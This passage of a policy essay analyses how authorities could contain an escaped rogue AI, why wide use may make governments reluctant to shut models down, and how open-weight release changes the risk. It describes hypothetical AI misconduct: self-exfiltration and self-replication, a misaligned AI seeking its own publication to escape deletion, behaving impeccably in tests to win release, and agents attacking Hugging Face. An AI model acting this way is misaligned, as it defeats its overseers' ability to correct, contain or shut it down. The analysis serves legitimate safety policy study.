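| 0 | Particular systems, up to one data centre | Little |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, cloud regions, parts of the network | Serious disruption |
| 2 | Power and industrial production | Catastrophic, probably affecting billions of people |

He expects few cases to fall just above Class 0, because an AI that survives the closure of one data centre has probably spread to so many places that closing two or three more won't stop it. Class 1 measures also work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. He describes a large population of agents, spread across cloud servers and consumer devices, that would be hard to eradicate even though each agent was only modestly capable. This population closely resembles the small model in the made-up case, which has 60,000 copies on ordinary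 computers.

A highly capable AI that has just escaped may depend on a few identifiable computers. Gruetzemacher calls this short period the "self-exfiltration window". It offers the best chance of stopping an escaped closed model, because the only other copies belong to its developer, who can secure them. The window helps less with an open-weight model, because even if authorities caught every copy in one rogue population, anyone with the weights and the hardware could start another.

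This also affects the second half of his plan. Once containment has stopped the AI from operating freely, he wants authorities to remove the threat completely before they lift any restrictions, because surviving copies may force them to start over. Complete removal is at least conceivable for a closed model. But if the weights had been published, they would remain on the drives of people who had nothing to do with the incident, so authorities could remove the rogue copies but not rule out new ones. They would have to rely on finding new outbreaks quickly, much as companies do with computer viruses.

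Nobody has tested Gruetzemacher's framework, and it omits detection and most of the international politics. Detection is the main difficulty when copies run on hijacked or private machines. His classes are more useful for showing how quickly the harm done by the response grows. Stopping a very large model in known data centres might take a Class 0 or Class 1 response. Trying to stop every copy of a small one could take Class 2 measures, which would do more harm than all but the worst AI could.

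He names one reliable way to keep a contained AI from ever returning: leaving the restrictions in place indefinitely. For instance, power could come back while the network and everything connected to it stayed off until people had replaced the equipment. He doubts anyone would choose this unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's survival.

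## Whether wide use makes governments and companies unwilling to switch a model off

An emergency order to shut down a model works only if somebody is willing to give it. As more people use a model, governments and companies may become less willing to stop it, even when they have good reason to think it dangerous. Officials who could close a data centre, or executives who could stop their own servers, may decide that too many people need the model.

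### Where the argument comes from

The argument does not seem to have a standard statement, and writers on AI risk tend to mention it while making some other point. In Karnofsky's scenario, governments hesitate to attack the AIs' headquarters because the AIs may have weapons and human allies. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, governments could eliminate the rogue copies by closing most data centres but think this would cost too much. Shlegeris doubted in a 2024 essay that developers would withdraw a model even after catching it trying to escape.

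Anthropic came close to making the argument in June 2026, when the US government restricted its newest models. The company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It mainly disputed the evidence and did not claim that a popular model should be immune from recall, but it used the number of users as part of its case.

Put together, the argument has four premises:

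1. Many people and organisations depend on the model.
2. Those users, and the companies that supply them, have political and economic weight.
3. The cost of stopping the model is certain, while people disagree about the danger.
4. No single actor is responsible for the decision.

The conclusion is that the people in charge will stop the model too late or not at all.

Wide use doesn't necessarily make a model hard to replace, because people mostly depend on what a model does rather than on that particular model. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch to a rival in an afternoon, but a hospital that has spent a year testing its software with one model can't switch that quickly.

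The third reason is that an official who switches a model off will be blamed for every service that fails as a result. If the decision prevents a disaster, nobody will see it, and some people will always say that it was never going to happen. Officials face the same problem in many kinds of public safety.

The fourth applies much more to open-weight models than to closed ones. Anthropic is clearly responsible for Fable 5, but Moonshot, a number of hosting companies and several governments could each wait for one of the others to act on K3.

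Even if all four premises are true, officials are sometimes right to leave a model running, because the harm from stopping it would outweigh the danger of letting it run.

### An AI that wants to be published

A misaligned AI might favour its own open release, because publication would give it copies that its developer can't delete and users who would object to losing it. In the follow-up to *AI 2027*, Agent-4 gains both by posting its weights online. An AI could also seek release less dramatically, by recommending it to its developer or behaving impeccably in pre-release tests. There is no public evidence that any real model has argued for its release for this reason.

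Publication also has drawbacks for such an AI. Anyone who downloads the weights can study them or retrain the model to have different goals, and each copy runs only on the hardware its owner provides. An AI that lacked Agent-4's power to stop anyone from changing its goals might be safer as a closed model with hundreds of millions of users, running on the best hardware available, at a company that would lose a lot of money by shutting it down. Agent-5 follows this strategy in the darker ending of the original *AI 2027*.

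Open release protects an AI against deletion but lets strangers retrain it, so whether the AI would prefer open release would depend on which of these it most needed to avoid. The first three premises apply to a popular closed model at least as well as to an open-weight one. Open release mainly adds the fourth premise and the surviving copies.

### A rule for deciding

A simple rule separates the effect of wide use from the effect of open release. Switch the model off if

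*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the model causes a disaster if it keeps running, *L* is the loss from that disaster, *r* is the share of the risk that switching off would remove, and *C* is the cost of stopping. Dividing both sides by *L* × *r* gives the lowest chance of disaster that would justify stopping:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*L* × *r*)

Suppose the disaster would cost $1 trillion. The other figures in this table are also invented for this example, except the 25%, which is the share of dangerous copies that a shutdown order reached in the earlier made-up case.

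| Model | *r* | *C* | Expected saving if *p* is 1% | Stop at *p* = 1%? | Lowest *p* that justifies stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, few users | 95% | $1 billion | $9.5 billion | Yes | 0.1% |
| Closed, many users | 95% | $20 billion | $9.5 billion | No | 2.1% |
| Closed, many users, good substitutes | 95% | $4 billion | $9.5 billion | Yes | 0.4% |
| Open-weight, many users | 25% | $8 billion | $2.5 billion | No | 3.2% |

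Wide use makes the losses from stopping the closed model twenty times as large, so the danger has to be twenty times as likely before stopping the model is worthwhile, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

Open release affects both sides of the rule. The cost falls from $20 billion to $8 billion, because users who lose one host can find another or run their own copy. But an order also removes little of the risk, because those copies survive it. In this example, stopping becomes harder to justify because *r* falls by about three quarters and *C* by only three fifths. It would have become easier if *C* had fallen proportionally more than *r*.

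Substitutes are a different matter when they are different models. If K3 can do most of what Fable 5 does, Fable 5's customers lose less when Anthropic withdraws it, and none of them is still running Fable 5. Publishing one model can therefore make another one cheaper to stop. The substitute may be dangerous too, though. If 80% of the risky use moves to a model that is half as dangerous, stopping the first model removes at most

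1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%

of the risk. In the third row of the table, this would raise the lowest *p* that justifies stopping from 0.4% to about 0.7%.

All of this assumes that whoever decides counts everybody's costs, which a company has little reason to do. Imagine that a company worth $100 billion runs the popular closed model in the second row. Stopping it would cost the company $5 billion, and its customers would bear the other $15 billion. A disaster would cost the world $1 trillion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth. Looking only at its own interests, it should stop the model when *p* is above

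5 ÷ (100 × 0.95) ≈ 5.3%

while the public would want it to stop at 2.1%. If the real chance is 4%, the company will keep running a model that everyone else would be better off without. This kind of reluctance is harmful, and the company need not misjudge the danger for it to happen.

Shared responsibility can have the same effect. Suppose an open-weight model has a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and ten companies that host it in equal shares together account for a quarter of that risk. Ordering all ten to stop would cost $8 billion and reduce the expected loss by $12.5 billion, so the order is worth giving. A single host accounts for only 2.5% of the risk. If it stops alone and nine tenths of its users move to the other hosts, it removes 0.25% of the risk, which is worth $125 million. A host that earns $200 million a year from the model would lose more than the world gained.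 Each of the ten could truthfully say that withdrawing the model on its own would achieve almost nothing. A government can solve this by ordering them all to stop at once, but asking them one by one will probably fail.

### The June 2026 order

The US government's order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is the clearest case so far of a government stopping a leading model. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June and turned both models off that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order barred all foreign nationals from accessing the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

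The government never published the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has done this fairly often for chips going to China, but an order this broad was unprecedented.

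The reason for it was misuse, and nobody alleged that either model had tried to escape. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

The order refutes the strongest form of the reluctance argument, that governments never dare to stop a popular model. This government stopped one within hours, on evidence the developer considered thin. But the order is a flawed test of the argument's weaker forms, for several reasons.

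Fable 5 was three days old, so few customers can have built anything that depended on it, and Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The harm was probably much smaller than "hundreds of millions of people" suggests, although Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public and Kahn thought the order could put investors off. The government also hadn't ordered a complete withdrawal. Anthropic cut off Americans because it couldn't tell them from foreigners, so we don't know whether officials would have chosen to cut them off.

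Politics may also have reduced officials' reluctance to act. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contract terms, and the Pentagon had since declared the company a supply chain risk. Some observers saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it. The company had described Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly, and Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that if a firm describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. If he is right, developers who warn the public about their own models make those models easier to stop.

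Anthropic's defence was partly about what the rule calls *r*. Anthropic tried the same task on other models and found that all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 removed almost none of the risk that worried the government, and the order fails the rule even if the withdrawal did only modest harm. The company also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching these conclusions, and the government has not published its own reasons. But the case raises the possibility that a government will be too quick to stop a model, which is missing from the reluctance argument.

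Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security problems and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. There is no public evidence that user complaints hastened the decision.

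Anthropic's new classifier made the reversal much easier. It caused more false alarms during ordinary coding, but it gave officials a less disruptive option than keeping the model off. They would not have this option with an open-weight model. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that the developer of such a model has very little control over how people use it. Officials worried about a published model would have to tolerate it or try to suppress it.

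*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Delaying a rollout is less disruptive than a recall because it takes nothing away from people who already rely on a model.

### The campaign for GPT-4o

User protests have led a developer to restore a withdrawn model at least once. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who thought of GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. Most of the "awakened" personas that Lopez described also ran on GPT-4o.

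OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o to move people to the newer model, not because it was dangerous. It therefore had little reason to resist the complaints, and giving in required only some computing power and a little embarrassment. We can't tell from this whether it would have given in if its safety staff had wanted the model gone. The campaign does show that a fairly small group of devoted users can matter more to a company than a much larger group who don't mind which model they get.

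The reprieve lasted about six months, until OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests. OpenAI reported that only about 0.1% of users were still choosing the model on a given day by then. Those users may have been as attached as ever, but most people had moved to something else, which made the model easier to retire. A developer that wants to retire a popular model can therefore wait for a successor to draw its users away, but in an emergency it would not have six months to wait.

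By contrast, OpenAI took only days to reverse an earlier update to the same model, released in April 2025, that made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with bad ideas. The previous version was ready to replace it, so users lost almost nothing. A company may need little persuading to withdraw a model when a good substitute exists.

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it controlled the servers. If it had published the weights, the model's admirers could have kept running it themselves, and many would have been glad to. Their attachment to the model would then have affected *r* as well as *C*.

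### A model caught trying to escape

Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-4o had tried to escape from its developer. Shlegeris doubts that even an escape attempt would settle whether to switch a model off, though it is about the most direct evidence of misalignment a developer could obtain. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* returns to the subject of his 2024 essay and argues that companies with strong evidence that their AIs are trying to escape "won't necessarily stop deploying them".

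Some of the reasons are legitimate. A responsible developer might keep using such a model because its work would greatly reduce the danger from other AIs, such as those of a less careful rival. In terms of the rule, stopping the model would then mean a loss of safety as well as a commercial loss. But any company can say this about its rivals, and several might say it about each other. Anthropic used a similar argument in February 2026, when it gave up its promise to pause if its protections fell behind.

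Redwood's post therefore proposes a minimum policy. A developer that finds one of its models seriously trying to escape, or sabotaging research, in normal use should tell the public and stop nearly all use of every model that is at least as capable. It should start again only if an independent group of safety experts, with no stake in the company, judges that this is the best way to reduce risk. Such a rule usefully takes the decision away from the people who would lose out by stopping. Shlegeris guesses that companies which deploy such models won't behave this responsibly.

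No developer has publicly had to decide whether to switch off a model that tried to copy out its weights during ordinary use. The closest case is OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that had no customers, and OpenAI soon stopped all work with it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public was using. That model evidently stayed available, since AISI ran new experiments with it after the attack.

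The reluctance argument predicts this pattern, but another possible explanation is that OpenAI judged the research model, which it had trained for persistence and collaboration, to be the more dangerous of the two. We would learn more from a case in which the popular model was clearly the more dangerous one.

### The open-weights letter

Political support for open-weight models grew quickly that summer. On 24 July 2026, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending these models. More than 200 companies and other organisations eventually signed it.

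The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published, and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still oppose a ban, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability, and because outside researchers can find flaws in open models that they could not see in closed ones. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) gives an example from the same month. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack on it, leading closed models refused the work on security grounds, so it used open models on its own computers instead. Restricting such models would therefore also do some harm to safety, which anyone applying the rule should count in *C*.

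The letter's signatories also warn against dependence on a few closed providers, which they call "single points of failure". Customers want to be sure that they won't lose what they have built, and the order against Fable 5 had shown six weeks earlier how suddenly a provider can disappear. It is hard to see how a published model could give law-abiding businesses that security without also hindering officials who want to stop a dangerous model, because both effects follow from the fact that nobody can take the model away.

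Axios observes that how a company makes money helps predict its view. NVIDIA sells more chips when there are more models, whoever makes them, while OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to models that only they hold. But OpenAI and Google both signed, although most of their models are closed. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that increasingly capable open models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release.

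The letter is good evidence for the second premise, that the companies involved have political influence, but it isn't direct evidence of unwillingness to stop a dangerous model. The signatories opposed advance restrictions on a whole class of models, and some of them might support emergency action against a particular one.

### The White House exemption

Eleven days after the letter, the White House showed companies its framework for testing advanced models before release. The framework came from an executive order Trump signed in early June. David Sacks, a White House adviser who favours open-weight AI, had helped keep the testing voluntary and limit it to 30 days when others wanted it mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

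Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covered only closed models and included a statement that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. The White House did not publish the document, so this account relies on people who attended the briefings.

The timing suggests that the industry had some influence. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary the week before. But the administration also had its own reasons. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* describes the exemption as a possible sign that it wanted more American open models after the alarm over Chinese ones. The framework could not have done much about the Chinese models anyway. It depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's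 "good graces", which China doesn't care about, according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). If most of the strongest open models come from China, testing the American ones removes only a small part of the risk.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the decision on other grounds. It argues that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so treating them identically would create paperwork without giving equal protection.

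The two kinds of model do differ after release, but before release they are in much the same position. The developer has the only copies, and nobody outside depends on them yet. Suppose that holding back the popular open-weight model for a month would have cost $100 million. Keeping it unpublished removes essentially all of the risk from that model, so a delay is worthwhile if the chance of a disaster is above

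0.1 ÷ (1,000 × 1) = 0.01%

with both sums in billions of dollars. After publication, the figure in the table is 3.2%, or 320 times as high. A closed model can go back to its developer for repairs if a problem appears later, as Fable 5 did, so a test before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

Some officials seem to have had doubts as well, and told companies at the briefing that adding open models was under consideration. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the level of the leading closed ones. Outsiders could not easily check whether it had done so, because the framework was still unpublished, according to a later CBS News report, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

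The exemption fits the second premise of the reluctance argument better than the first. Nobody can depend on a model that doesn't exist yet, so the government was responding to the people who expected to build, sell and use future ones. A government that exempted future open models from even a voluntary 30-day test would presumably find it harder to restrict one that thousands of businesses were using. But reports of a change of mind appeared within ten days, so the industry's victory may not have been secure.

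### After a first disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about the open-weights letter, Scott Alexander expects governments to overcome their reluctance as soon as something goes badly wrong. He was not answering Shlegeris, but his argument amounts to a reply. He cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Covid pandemic and the Hugging Face incident as evidence that "the body politic hates preparing for impending threats" but loves reacting to them afterwards, sometimes too strongly.

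Alexander thinks criminals will probably use open models for large-scale hacking and do billions of dollars of damage, and that governments will then panic and ban such models. He expects the same with biological weapons, because AI would make an attack twice as deadly long before it made one a thousand times deadlier, and two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax mailing would be enough to bring on a ban. He concludes that safety advocates should state their predictions honestly and save their political capital for other causes. He thinks the coalition behind open weights is too strong to beat before a disaster and deserves a chance to show that open models can be used safely.

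Panic would change the estimates that go into the rule. Suppose a first disaster convinces officials that there is a 20% chance of a second one that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is then $200 billion, and stopping is worthwhile for every model in the table.

| Model | Expected loss that stopping removes | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | $190 billion | $10 billion |
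| Open-weight | $50 billion | $150 billion |

A government that waits for the first disaster can still prevent most of the second if the model is closed, but if the weights are open, three quarters of the danger remains however determined the government has become. A ban could keep newer and more capable models out of circulation, which might matter more in the long run, but it would come too late for the model that caused the disaster. Alexander's reply is therefore a stronger argument that governments would be willing to act than that their actions would work.

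His partial answer is that the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years, and if they are well aligned, they can warn people of what is coming and help them prepare. He also acknowledges that his pattern might fail for biological weapons. Such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempt during the short period when AI would make one only slightly worse, in which case the first disaster would be a large one.

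The Hugging Face incident doesn't support him very well so far. The AI Kill Switch Act followed within days but was still in committee four months later, and the White House left open models out of its testing framework. Perhaps the incident, which killed nobody, was too small to set off the reaction he describes. If so, he is counting on a small warning to come first when small warnings may not be enough.

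Alexander makes one explicit exception, for a superintelligent AI that means to take over. Such an AI would try to give no warning until it was ready, so he says waiting for a first disaster would be "folly". He wants people to prepare for that danger, whatever the political consequences.

His exception doesn't cover Shlegeris's case, in which a developer catches a less capable AI trying to escape and stops it in time. The developer would have excellent evidence of danger but no victims, and possibly no witnesses outside the company. Governments react to harm that the public can see. Unless the developer discloses the attempt, it will be the one deciding whether to switch the model off, and it would lose the most by doing so.

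## Whether open release raises or lowers the danger from an escaped model

A developer can no longer stop every copy of a model once the model has escaped or its weights have been published. But escape and publication put the model in different hands, so it doesn't follow that publishing a model is as bad as letting it escape, or that an escape hardly matters when so many capable models are already public.

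### The same model, escaped or published

Suppose a leading closed model copies itself to a rented server and nobody notices, or its developer publishes the model instead.

| | One copy escapes | The developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the weights | The developer, the AI and anyone who helped it | Everyone who downloads them |
| Who knows that copies are outside | Perhaps nobody | Everybody |
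| Hardware the copies can use | What the AI can rent, earn or steal | Whatever its users own or rent |
| Chance of stopping every copy | Fair, if someone finds it early | Almost none |
| Who can use the model for defence | The developer and its customers | Everyone |

Once a model's weights are published, copies are already outside the developer's control, so the model would not need to steal its weights or persuade an engineer to leak them. Publication removes the need for accomplices only by allowing the outcome that security measures against them were meant to prevent.

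A model that has copied itself out on its own initiative has also shown that it will act against its developer. Most copies of a published model will be summarising documents and writing code for their owners, so the average published copy is less worrying than an escaped one. But there are far more published copies, and publishing a model that was inclined to escape does not remove the inclination.

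A rough comparison needs only three quantities. Let *g* be the chance that the model gets out if the developer tries to keep it closed, *E* the expected harm if it does, and *R* the expected harm if the developer releases it. Leaving aside any harm the model does while the developer still controls it, release lowers the danger only if

*R* < *g* × *E*

If *g* is 5%, open release lowers the danger only if it does less than a twentieth of the harm of an escape, so having the model would have to help defenders prevent more than 95% of that harm. If the developer's security is so poor that *g* is 60%, that threshold falls to 40%. People who expect spies to steal the best models anyway may therefore see little harm in publishing them, though a spy agency would probably keep its copy to itself, which would also make *E* smaller.

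### What a developer gives up

*R* is large partly because publication removes most of the precautions that a closed developer can take. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists them: detecting misuse, improving safeguards when someone finds a weakness, withdrawing the model, and controlling who has access, which the other three depend on.

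The safeguards that remain are those trained into the weights, and in current open models they are often weak. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. CAISI found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop working attacks on software and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. Safeguards also barely interfered with AISI's hacking tests.

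Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally damage a model's safety training when they adapt it to their own work, and that standard tests often miss the change. This is a bigger concern for loss of control than for misuse, because a criminal who removes a model's refusals does so knowingly, while a company that adapts a model to process invoices may not know that it has also made the model more willing to get around restrictions.

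No one monitors all the copies, either. METR's tester thought that a Claude model working against Anthropic would be caught within days or weeks, because Anthropic monitors its agents. Each operator of a published model decides how to monitor its own copy, so the most careless operator sets the level of risk. Some operators will also intend harm. In April 2023, an anonymous developer gave an early agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It achieved nothing, and OpenAI could have cut it off because it ran on OpenAI's models, but no company could cut off an agent running on downloaded weights.

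Publication could also make it harder to pause AI development. A pause would be easiest to enforce while progress depends on a few companies with enormous data centres. A public model that can do AI research would let other people continue the work, and better techniques reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs. Imagine that governments cap the size of training runs for two years:

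| Pace of research outside the pause | Time to halve the computing needed | What a run at the cap is worth after two years |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2012 to 2023 | 8 months | 8 times as much computing |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5.3 months | 23 times as much computing |

Even the first row probably overestimates the outsiders, since well-funded laboratories made most of the past progress, and experiments themselves need computing power. Governments could also limit the hardware, but they would have to keep tightening the limit, and do so faster if a capable research model were publicly available.

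### Greenblatt's estimates

Few people have tried to quantify the harms and benefits of an open release. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris's at Redwood Research, did so in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Greenblatt considered what would happen if a model that definitely could give such help had open weights.

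He estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, about 100,000 extra deaths a year in expectation, mostly from a small chance of a terrible event. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people by his count, and he thought such models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". An increase of exactly 0.1% would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total implies either an increase nearer 0.3% or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large.

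Even so, he concluded that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and thought open models would lower it a little, by helping safety researchers outside the companies and by showing the public what AI can do. Very little help would be enough. He expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, which is about 1.6 billion people. A release that cost 100,000 lives would pay for itself if it reduced those deaths by

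100,000 ÷ 1,600,000,000 ≈ 0.006%

or one part in 16,000.

The same calculation could just as easily count against release, because if release raised the risk of takeover by one part in 16,000, it would double the expected deaths. The answer depends almost entirely on whether open models make a takeover slightly more or slightly less likely, and nobody can measure an effect that small. Greenblatt himself mentions that open models could help outsiders advance AI's general abilities, which he thinks is probably bad. A reader pointed out that open models would also give nearly the best abilities to states such as North Korea, which probably could not build a leading model from scratch.

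Greenblatt did not recommend publishing. He called it "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and thought a company that did so on its own authority would be acting aggressively. But he advised people worried about takeover not to spend their political capital fighting publication, and not to oppose open models early just to set a precedent.

Greenblatt expected his view to change once models could speed up progress in AI techniques by about 1.5 times, or could replicate and adapt on their own. The best models may now be close to both. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI research, though it based this on expected progress. In Palisade's tests, small open-weight models have copied themselves between poorly protected machines. Greenblatt guessed that large companies and governments would probably not want to publish weights by then. The support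 for the open-weights letter in the summer of 2026 makes that guess look optimistic.

### The case for openness

Ben Brooks, a Harvard fellow, used to run public policy for the open-model company Stability AI. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), he warns of a different danger, "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent an essential technology from a handful of firms. Users of an open model can inspect it for hidden faults, adapt it to their own field and run it without showing anyone their data. He wants powerful open models to be legal by default, with restrictions only where there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that can't be reduced by less burdensome means.

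He also thinks people expect too much of safeguards built into models, when banks can block payments, security firms can fix software, and companies that synthesise DNA can check their orders. This is a good point about rogue AI as well as criminals. In the UK institute's replication tests, the obstacle that models could not get past at all was a bank's identity check, which works the same way whether a model's weights are open or closed.

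Brooks's appeal to evidence has held up less well. In August 2025, he wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". Within a year, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and AISI had recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. His standard of waiting for firm evidence is also much safer when a decision can be reversed, and he concedes that a published model may be impossible to withdraw if its dangers come to light later.

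The attack on Hugging Face gave supporters of open models their best practical example. The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents and wanted AI to help reconstruct what had happened, which meant submitting real attack commands to a model. The leading closed models, which Fortune identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. No stolen credentials or attack data had to leave its systems.

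The attacking agents ran on closed models, so closed weights did not prevent the attack. Defenders investigated it with the help of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 was presumably weaker than OpenAI's research model, but it was good enough to read a log, which suggests that defenders don't always need the best model.

Hugging Face therefore advised other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own hardware, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A developer of closed models could solve much of the problem by giving known defenders a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such a developer could still cut off access, but investigators would have to send their data to another company,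 possibly the one they were investigating.

It is also unclear whether defenders gain as much as attackers from the same model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a disagreement between Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, and Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI. Delangue says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. Both may be right about different victims, since Hugging Face had engineers and GPUs to spare and most hospitals don't.

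Access to weights helps some safety research. AISI's Model Transparency team uses open weights, and outsiders can't study a closed model's internal workings without its developer's permission. But one reader of Greenblatt's post found little sign that safety researchers had used the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and said they mostly worked with much smaller models. Greenblatt replied that researchers also use models with 70 billion parameters and would probably move to bigger ones. If the reader is right, publishing small models would provide most of the research benefit, and the case for publishing the largest would depend on competition and independence.

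The argument about power also applies to escape. A single closed model that ran much of the economy would have enormous influence without leaving its servers. It might be misaligned, or the managers who control it might misuse it. Using a variety of models from different developers would spread that risk, but open release produces less variety than the number of models suggests. Brooks counts more than 160,000 versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which presumably share many of its strengths and flaws.

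### How far open models trail

Many people who worry about AI takeover are not very worried about open models, because the best closed ones are ahead. They expect any dangerous ability to appear first at a company that is watching for it, which will give everyone else some months to prepare. When an open model catches up, they expect defenders to have stronger closed models to use against it.

Several groups have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. AISI compares models on its own hacking tests, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a version of Epoch's index to hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026)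 compares models by the length of task they can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the most recent figure, based on the first day a public closed model reached the open model's score.

| Measured by | Ability | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
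| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

Estimates of the lag depend a good deal on the method. Epoch's estimate rises from four months to six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. Raschka's three-month estimate is for the best Chinese open model, while the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

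There is no clear sign that the lag is disappearing. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend line from one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not take this very seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days by Raschka's measure, which uses a different index from the same firm.

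Closed models' true lead over open ones is probably longer than these figures suggest. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and that closed companies don't always release their best models. But outsiders get no warning of an unreleased model unless the company describes it, so the lag between released models is a better guide to how long they have to prepare.

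The lag may be short partly because open developers learn from closed models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai, the model's developer, did not respond to Axios. If the researchers are right, better protection against distillation would lengthen the lag, and open models would be unlikely to take the lead through copying alone.

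### When a few months' lead is not enough

Some AI safety writers think this argument expects too much of the leading companies. A company that sees the danger first may keep quiet for commercial reasons. Researchers do not agree on what would count as a warning, so even an honest report might lead to debate instead of action. Other developers may keep publishing their models, and no major government has committed to stopping them.

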